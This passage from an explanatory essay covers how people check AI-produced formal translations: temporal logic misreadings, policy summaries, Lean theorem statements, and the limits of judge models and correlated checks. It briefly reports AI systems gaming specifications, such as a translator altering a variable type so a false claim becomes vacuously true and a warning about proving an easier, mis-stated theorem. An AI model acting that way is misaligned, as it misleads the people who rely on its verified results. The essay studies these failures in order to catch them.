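| Students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers who had used temporal logic | 15% | 28% |
| Later students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Reading is clearly easier than writing, which supports letting a model write the formula and a person check it. But even the researchers misread about one short formula in seven. Some mistakes were common:

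| Formula | Misreading | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `red until green` | Red may stay on forever | Green comes on at some point, and red stays on until then |
| `red → next next next red` | Whenever red is on, it is on again three steps later | If red is on at the start, it is on again three steps later |
| `always (red → next (not red and next red))` | Red blinks forever | If red ever comes on, it blinks from then on |

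Half of one group of students and nine of the eleven later students made the first mistake. In English, "keep the door locked until the inspector arrives" doesn't imply that the inspector will come, but in this logic `until` requires that the inspector eventually does. A back-translation that keeps the word "until" would hide this difference.

Researchers had found similar problems in the 1990s with Z, a notation for specifying software. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot gave reasoning tasks to 120 people who knew Z and had some training in logic. One of their four experiments was about "if" rules. An equivalent rule for the shop is that if the total is over 100 dollars, the fee is 0. Participants gave correct answers 98% of the time to questions like working out the fee when the total is 120 dollars.

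If the fee is 0, readers can't conclude anything about the total, because the shop may also deliver small orders for free. On the hardest version of this question, 45% of participants drew a conclusion anyway. That mistake amounts to swapping the two halves of the rule, so a reader who makes it may well approve a translation with the halves swapped.

Experience helps. Vinter and colleagues fitted a model that adds up a score z for the reader's expertise, the kind of inference and the material, and converts it into a probability of answering correctly:

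p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

For this question with abstract material, their coefficients give z = −0.28 for a novice and 1.50 for an expert, or about 43% and 82%. These are rough averages because the model explains only 18% of the variation in the answers. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) also found that errors depended on negation and on whether the rule had realistic content. Realistic material helped with "if" rules, but in the other experiments people often did better with abstract symbols.

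In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. A second reviewer is little help with such errors because they may make the same mistake, just as a second model may repeat the first model's misreading.

### Showing what a rule allows

Readers do much better when a program works out the consequences for them. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested this in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, using policies that control who can open which files in cloud storage. These policies can be hard to read because some statements grant access and others take it away.

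Their tool, PolicySummarizer, works in three steps:

1. A program computes a pattern that matches exactly the file paths a policy allows. For one short policy, the pattern had more than 4,000 characters.
2. A language model rewrites it as a shorter pattern. In this example, the result was any mp3 file in one folder and any text file in another.
3. A program counts the paths that both patterns match and divides by the number that at least one of them matches. If the ratio is below a limit set by the user, the tool returns the long pattern instead.

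A ratio of 1 means that the two patterns agree on all paths up to a fixed length. Accepting a lower ratio gives more readable summaries but lets some errors through, so careful reviews should require a ratio of 1.

In the user study, 41 graduate students and software engineers did two tasks, first with the raw policies and then with the tool. One task was to find out what a policy allowed, and the other was to compare two versions of a policy:

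| Question | Correct with the raw policy | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which files does the policy allow? | 61% | 100% |
| Name an allowed file outside the intended area | 71% | 85% |
| Which files became accessible? | 44% | 95% |
| Which files are no longer accessible? | 39% | 93% |

The improvement on the second question was not statistically significant. On the last two, the correct answer was "none", because the versions looked different but allowed the same files. Most people who read the raw policies reported changes that did not exist, whereas people in the capture-the-flag game had missed real faults. The wording of the question may explain some of this, since asking people to list the changes suggests that there are some.

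Participants always used the tool second, so practice could account for part of the improvement. To estimate how much, the researchers assumed that practice explained the whole gain on the second question, where mistakes fell by half. At that rate, practice would have raised the score in the last row from 39% to about 70%, still well below the observed 93%.

The tool also did the hard part by computing the differences, so participants only had to read and understand a summary of them. The study did not test whether they could tell if a policy matched what somebody had wanted. People have to make that judgment themselves, and a short list of allowed files makes it much easier.

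### Tying each part to a phrase

Another way to help readers is to show them which words each part of a formula came from. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) has a model translate a sentence into temporal logic and list the phrase each part translates. The user can correct one part, and the model then rewrites the whole formula.

For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool's first answer was wrong:

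```
always (a and b)     -- wrong
always (a → b)       -- right
```

The first line requires a and b to hold all the time. Correcting the part for "b holds as well" was enough to fix it.

The tool also makes ambiguous phrases easier to notice. For example, the expert who wrote "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps" meant that b holds immediately or one step later, but the tool's formula required b exactly two steps later. Other readers might expect b at both of the next two steps. The tool displays "in the next two steps" next to its formula, so the reader can see which meaning the model used.

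Five experts wrote 36 deliberately difficult sentences. OpenAI's Codex translated 16 correctly at first and 31 after up to three rounds of corrections. The researchers made the corrections and knew what each sentence was meant to say, so the result shows that the errors were easy to repair, but not that an ordinary user would have found them. Newer models would also make fewer initial errors.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models explain which part of a requirement each part of the formula comes from, and discusses a program that draws formulas as timelines. A timeline could prevent the misreading of `until`, because it would have to show green coming on. The explanations call for more caution, because a model that gets a formula wrong also writes its explanation.

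### Fifty theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*

Even experts who carefully write and review formal statements make mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes AnnalsChallenge, a set of 50 Lean statements of theorems from a leading mathematics journal. Mathematicians with experience in Lean spent ten months writing the statements by hand, then reviewed each one in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and differences from the original paper.

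They then had AI models audit every file, first Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors in the statement and its definitions, test special cases, and look for an easy proof or disproof. People reviewed every finding.

| Result of the audits | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing of mathematical importance | 32 |
| A mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
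| A missing assumption in the published paper | 7 |

After expert review, 22% of the Lean statements still had a mistake, even though most were among the easiest in the journal to state in Lean. The group corrected all of these mistakes before publishing the set. By October, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements, and the group had found no more mistakes.

The gaps in the papers were mostly trivial for a mathematician. One theorem about polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2. Another has an upper bound containing the logarithm of a number that can be 1, which makes the logarithm 0 and the bound fail. Experts skip such cases because they know what the author means, which may also be why they overlook the same cases in a Lean statement.

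The human reviewers had found other problems. In one paper, the definition of a constant had "least" where it needed "greatest". In another, they suspected that two sets had to be measurable (roughly, to have a well-defined size), and the paper's author confirmed it. Twelve authors answered questions about their work.

This suggests dividing the work so that models go through every definition and try the odd cases that people find tedious or overlook. People can then judge each finding and, if the source text is ambiguous, ask its author what it means. As with other judge models, a single run will probably miss some defects. A counterexample is more useful than a verdict alone.

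The project doesn't show how many errors remain or how many false alarms the reviewers had to read. Running the audit first is also risky, because a reader who already leans towards approving may read less carefully after a model has reported no problems.

### A reading procedure

In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor say that learning to read Lean is much quicker than learning to write proofs in it. In a typical theorem, the variables and hypotheses come before a colon, the conclusion comes after it, and the proof follows `:=`. The reader can skip the proof, but has to read what follows `:=` in a definition because that is the definition's content.

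One group of researchers trained their colleagues with a game in which a model wrote two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle mistake, and the colleagues had to find the mistake. Siu and colleagues recommend something similar for real checks. Asking people which of several versions is right, instead of whether a single version is, might reduce the tendency to approve. Planting errors is also a way to measure how reliable a reader is, since someone who finds six out of ten planted errors has probably missed some real ones too.

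The following procedure targets the errors that readers most often miss:

1. **Expand every definition.** Continue until each term is familiar or comes from a library with proved facts about it. A familiar name is not enough, as the mix-up between Ramsey numbers and size Ramsey numbers showed.
2. **State the range of each quantifier.** For every "for all" and "there exists", say which objects it covers, where they start, and whether the choice may depend on an earlier one.
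3. **Remove one clause at a time.** Work out which new cases the statement would then cover.
4. **Look up the language's conventions.** Check division, subtraction, rounding and functions at points where they normally have no value.

For a theorem, the third step has three possible results:

| Without the clause, the statement also covers | What this means |
|---|---|
| Cases that the source text excludes | The clause is needed |
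| Cases that the source text includes | The clause makes the translation too loose |
| Nothing new | The clause is redundant, or another clause is wrong |

This step can't find a missing clause. To find one, the reader has to go through the source text phrase by phrase and try unusual cases, such as zero and the empty set. No controlled test of the whole procedure seems to exist, so its benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

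### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, the one behind the 17-million-line proof, is short enough to try this on:

```
∀ (s : ℂ)                              -- for every complex number s,
  (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)              -- if zeta is 0 at s,
  (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))     -- s is not -2, -4, -6, ...,
  (_ : s ≠ 1),                         -- and s is not 1,
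  s.re = 1 / 2                         -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

The only unfamiliar definition is `riemannZeta`. Where the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., and there is only one way to extend it smoothly to every other complex number except 1. Mathlib constructs it through several intermediate functions, which are hard to follow. But as Loeffler and Stoll describe, the library also contains proofs of well-known facts about the zeta function, such as ζ(2) = π²/6 and the formula that connects it with the primes. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to have all these properties.

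The first quantifier covers all complex numbers, so the statement doesn't leave out zeros in any region. The second covers the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) starts at −2. If they started at 1, as in many textbooks, the clause would exclude only −4, −6 and so on, and the statement would be false because zeta is 0 at −2.

Now remove the clauses in turn:

| Clause removed | What gets in | Result |
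|---|---|---|
| Zeta is 0 at s | Almost every complex number | False, for example at s = 2 |
| s is not −2, −4, −6, ... | The "trivial" zeros | False, for example at s = −2 |
| s is not 1 | Only the number 1, where Mathlib's zeta isn't 0 | Equivalent to the original |

Artificial Wasteland proved the last two rows in Lean, so the third clause is redundant. The reason it is there involves one of Lean's conventions.

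The zeta function goes to infinity at 1, so it has no value there. But functions in Lean must have a value at every input, so Mathlib's version has one at 1 too. That value is a by-product of how the function is constructed. One step subtracts 1/(1 − s), which at s = 1 is 1/0. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the remaining steps still produce a number.

Loeffler first announced the formal statement without the clause. Kevin Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that nobody knew what that number was. If it had been 0, then s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis was true. Loeffler and Stoll needed what they call a "lengthy and quite delicate computation" to find the value:

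ζ(1) = (γ − log 4π) / 2 ≈ −0.98

Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The value is not 0, so the original statement happened to be correct. With the extra clause, readers don't need to know any of this. An automatic check for unnecessary hypotheses would flag the clause, but removing it would make the statement harder to read.

More than a year before the proof, Loeffler and Stoll also warned that an AI system might exploit an oversight like this by proving or disproving a much easier statement. The same fourth step applies to the 1/2 in the last line, because 1/2 is 0 in Lean for natural numbers. Here it is one half, because `s.re` is a real number.

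The release's own statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new, so they need at least as much care. According to one of them, if such a function is 0 at s, and the real part of s is strictly between 0 and 1, then the real part is 1/2. The lower limit appears in Lean as `0 < s.re`. A reader could easily miss that `<`, but changing it to `≤` would make the statement false, as Artificial Wasteland proved in Lean. One of these functions is zeta multiplied by 1 − 2⁻ˢ, and the extra factor is 0 at s = 0 and at points about 9.06 apart along the line where the real part is 0. A prover would have got stuck trying to prove the false statement. If the statement had covered only real parts between 1/4 and 3/4, it would have been too weak. The same proof would still have worked, and only a reader who compared the range with the source text could have noticed the error.

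## Deciding whether to use a translation and what its result then shows

No single check finds every kind of error, so people usually combine several. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the checks miss the same errors.

### What a second check adds

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose a model writes 1,000 translations, of which 100 are wrong. A set of test cases catches 80 of the wrong ones. It also rejects 5% of the 900 correct ones, because a few of the tests are mistaken. That leaves 20 wrong translations and 855 correct ones, so 2.3% of those that pass are wrong.

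A second check with the same false-alarm rate could be a person who reads the formulas, or a judge model that has trouble with the same sentences as the tests:

| Checks | Wrong ones left | Good ones left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Tests | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Tests, then a reader who catches half of the remaining errors | 10 | 812 | 1.2% |
| Tests, then a judge model that catches a tenth of them | 18 | 812 | 2.2% |

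The reader and the judge model each reject about 43 good translations, but the reader finds ten errors and the judge model finds two.

The judge model could, on its own, catch 80 of the original 100 errors, as many as the tests do, but 78 of those could be errors that the tests also catch. Using both checks would then leave 18 wrong translations, while someone who assumed that the checks were independent would expect only four, or 0.5%.

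In general, a check multiplies the odds that a translation is wrong by

m / (1 − f)

where m is the share of wrong translations that it misses, among those that reach it, and f is the share of good ones that it rejects. This is 0.21 for the tests, 0.53 for the reader and 0.95 for the judge model. A check that rejects 5% of all translations, right or wrong, has a factor of 1 and achieves nothing.

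People can estimate m for a second check by planting errors, running the first check, and counting how many of the errors it missed are caught by the second. The estimate will probably be optimistic.

Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean shows how badly checks with shared blind spots can fail. Bastounis and colleagues report that other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. The project counted 56% of one book's target statements as formalized, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, went through them and could not find one without a fatal error.

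Automatic retries can also undo much of a check's benefit. Suppose the 100 wrong translations come from sentences that the model mistranslates every time, and a judge model has an 80% chance of catching each wrong attempt. If the system retranslates each rejected sentence until a version passes, up to five attempts in total, about 67 of the 100 get through (1 − 0.8⁵ is 0.67). Nearly all the good translations pass too, so about 7% of the accepted translations are wrong, compared with 2.3% without retries. If the system retries only once and then asks a person, 36 of the 100 get through.

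### Matching the checks to the use

Whether another check is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. In the example, the reader lowers the chance of an error by about 1.1 percentage points. If a wrong answer costs 20 dollars, that reduction is worth about 21 cents, much less than the reader's time. If a wrong rule in a company's policy costs 50,000 dollars, the same reduction is worth more than 500 dollars, and the judge model's contribution would be worth about 60 dollars, before counting the cost of its false alarms.

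Policies also contain many rules. If each of 30 rules has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.023)³⁰ ≈ 50%

With the reader, it is still about 30%. Checking that is good enough for a single question can therefore be far too weak for a policy.

The following procedure takes both the stakes and the amount of reuse into account. Each row includes the checks in the rows above it, where they apply:

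| Use | Checks on the translation | Checks on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| One low-stakes question | Compile it, test for contradictory premises, try one or two cases with known answers | Compare any witness with the source text |
| One question where a mistake is costly | Get a second translation, and have someone read every clause | For "optimal" or "impossible", find out which premises the result used and trace each to the source text |
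| A policy that decides thousands of cases | Test both sides of every limit, and ask the policy's owner wherever two translations disagree | Check a sample of decisions and the facts behind them |
| A major theorem | Fix the statement before the search for a proof, have experts read all its definitions, and run the comparator and several kernels | Read the written argument too, if anyone wants to rely on it |

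For a single question about delivery, the first row takes about a minute. If the answer seems odd, the customer can also ask the shop.

For a policy, someone who knows what the rules are meant to achieve should read the clauses, and someone who knows the formal language should review its conventions. It also helps to store the test cases with the translation, along with a record of who approved each rule.

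If 300 randomly chosen decisions contain no mistake, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but the sample can still miss a rare error. Suppose the shop has the "at least 100" error and one order in 500 comes to exactly 100 dollars. A random sample of 300 orders has a 55% chance of containing none of them, so the sample should include some orders at each limit. It should also include decisions that nobody has complained about, since customers will often tell the shop when they pay too much for delivery but probably won't when they pay too little.

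For theorems, the certification of the Riemann hypothesis by the Lean and Mathlib communities is a good model. Sutherland also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official copies, byte for byte, which is a check that is easy to forget. All matched. An altered definition in the local copy of Mathlib would have changed the statement's meaning without changing how it looked on the page.

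### When to check again

An approval applies to one translation of one source text, with one version of each definition the translation uses. Four kinds of change can make the approval out of date.

When the source text changes, someone has to compare the new clauses with their formulas and should also rerun all the old tests, because a new rule can contradict an old one even if both translations are faithful. The shop's rules on express and free delivery are an example.

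**The library changes.** During Lean's development, definitions and theorems written for one version could break in the next, according to a book review on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Such breaks are visible, but *Formal Conjectures* warns that updates can also change what a statement means. Its maintainers therefore publish frozen releases, such as `bench-v1-lean4.29.0`, in which the problems and the versions of Lean and Mathlib stay the same. They never correct a frozen release and instead put any repairs in the next one. Users who move to a newer library should rerun their test lemmas and compare the definitions that the statement depends on.

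A stored translation needs no new check when the model changes, because it doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. But many systems translate each new question or extract new facts from each document. A new model may make different mistakes in that work, so people have to measure the error and false-alarm rates again.

**Someone changes the program that follows the rules.** A faithful translation of the shop's policy doesn't guarantee that the checkout program obeys it. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, discuss this gap for software in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). In one example, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a data store that uses a method called Raft to keep several computers in agreement. Claude returned more or less the specification printed in the original Raft paper. That specification passed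 every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only around 46% for matching the real program.

Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results. The shop could put last month's orders through both the translated rule and the checkout program. This wouldn't prove that they always agree, but it takes little work and the shop can repeat it after every update.

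### The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Even after a translation has passed, people have to be careful about what they conclude from the result. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a good example because it came with both a written paper and Lean code.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a team of AI agents found a proof that it can, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The proof establishes statements C and D of the four in the official problem. The formal statement came almost unchanged from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, so OpenAI's system had not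 chosen a convenient one.

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found differences, including one in Lemma 8.6. Given a smooth periodic function F of two variables with an average of 0, the lemma finds the function whose derivative in a certain fixed direction is F, then bounds that function's first m derivatives using the derivatives of F. The paper's bound needs the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first m + 5.

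The reason lies in how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves with different frequencies k. Three things affect how much a wave can contribute to the result:

- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to about |k|ᵐ.
- Undoing the directional derivative multiplies it by up to about |k|.
- A limit on the first r derivatives of F divides it by about |k|ʳ.

The contribution is therefore at most about |k|ᵐ⁺¹⁻ʳ, which is |k|⁻³ in the paper and |k|⁻⁴ in Lean. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size close to n is proportional to n, so the paper's total behaves like 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + ..., which is finite. The paper's version of this step looks sound, but Lean has checked only a weaker version.

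The paper and the Lean version also bound the pressure differently. The paper uses its bound to show that two solutions are the same, and that bound depends on how large the difference between the solutions is within a certain region. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses different inequalities. Neither bound is simply a stronger version of the other.

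Such changes are to be expected from the way these systems work. The model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this loop compares the argument with the paper. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the risk with a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1:

```
(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2     -- the factors in the false proof
(x - 1)^2 * (x + 1)     -- the correct factors
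```

At x = 0, the first line is −1 and the second is 1, so the proof is false. When asked for a Lean version of it, GPT-6 Astra returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the code compiled could have concluded that the original proof was right.

A translator can also turn a false claim into a true one by changing the statement. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the benchmark FaithformBench, where the source text claims that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). A specialised translation model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim is vacuously true.

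In the Navier–Stokes case, the statement was fixed in advance, so only the argument could change. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But anyone who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 or learn the method can't rely on the code to check the paper.

Checking the paper itself would mean comparing every lemma and step with the Lean proof, which the researchers describe as delicate and very time-consuming work. Models can help find possible discrepancies. When the researchers named a lemma or estimate and asked GPT-6 Astra for discrepancies, it took a little over three minutes each time. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the work, because somebody would still have to compare the two arguments.

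Even a faithful translation may not state the problem people care about. Statement C allows an external force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a carefully designed one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts think of the problem without such a force. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't be extended to that case. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett. The official wording from 2000 explicitly includes the force, so the mismatch is not a translation error.

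| Question | What the Lean proof shows |
|---|---|
| Can the equations break down under a smooth external force? | Yes |
| Is each lemma in the paper correct as written? | Nothing, unless the same lemma is in the code |
| Can the equations break down without an external force? | Nothing |

Some mathematicians want more than confirmation that a result is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". To know that a result is true, in his sense, he has to study the argument and convince himself, and checking a translation is no substitute for that.

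### Papers whose code proves a different theorem

Readers of the papers OpenAI released in October can't assume that the Lean code covers the main result. The code omits the main result for roughly 38 of the 290 results that have Lean code, or about 13%. In the paper on Lech's conjecture, for example, the full conjecture still depends on the written argument, as it would without any code.

Xena suspects that OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalizations were complete. It sees no reason to think that the other files would fail its four tests, but as of November nobody had run the tests systematically. OpenAI's written arguments sometimes contain mistakes. Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error.

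A paper could show what its code covers by printing its main theorem next to the headline theorem in the code and listing any results the code leaves out.

### Why no program can resolve every ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to rule out reliable translation altogether. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. For some particular e, it defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

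pₑ(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(nₑ + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last step is school algebra, but r has no meaning unless nₑ exists. Suppose the equation is x₁ + x₂ − n = 0. It has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. A careless Lean translation compiles anyway because it uses Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. This makes r equal to 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 4.

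To avoid this mistake every time, a translator would have to know when nₑ exists. With nine or more unknowns, no program can decide this for every e. The proof has three main steps:

1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on the input n. This is a famous result from work on Hilbert's tenth problem.
2. The number nₑ then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
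3. Deciding this is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program stops on one given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem.

Even a machine that could solve the halting problem would not be enough. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stopped on all of them, the search would never end. The theorem shows that no other method works in every case either. Bastounis and colleagues add more layers of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition to get harder and harder versions, without limit.

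The theorem applies to a translator that must handle every e, always give a final answer and never be wrong. People who use translations rarely need this. They have one statement, such as the one with x₁ + x₂ − n, which a line of algebra settles. Still, for any reliable set of axioms, there is some e for which the axioms can't settle whether nₑ exists, because otherwise a program could decide every case by searching all possible proofs. Nothing suggests that such cases are common in ordinary textbooks, let alone in delivery rules.

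It is also debatable whether the example is ambiguous. The sentence has one clear meaning, but it assumes something that may be false. Asking the textbook's author would not necessarily help to find out whether nₑ exists, since the author may not know. The author can say whether the book takes this for granted, though, and the translation can then include it as a hypothesis:

```
theorem t (h : ∃ n, NoSolution n) : ...
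```

In this version, if some n has no solution, the identity holds for the r defined from the smallest such n. The translator doesn't have to decide whether the hypothesis is true. The statement may turn out to be vacuous, but its assumption is explicit, so anyone who wants to use the result knows what to check. A translator that can ask a question or answer "I don't know" is outside the scope of the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy translator would often have to admit that it doesn't know.

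Most everyday ambiguities are much easier to resolve. If the shop's manager says the 100 dollars refer to the total before any discount code, that settles the matter. Resolving an ambiguity is harder if the author is dead, as with many of Erdős's problems, or if a committee wrote the text and its members disagree about what it means.

Sometimes the rule's author never considered the case. A manager who hadn't thought about discount codes can't report how the rule was meant to apply to them, and has to decide now. The shop should then change the wording on its website as well as the formula, so that customers can read the same rule the solver applies.
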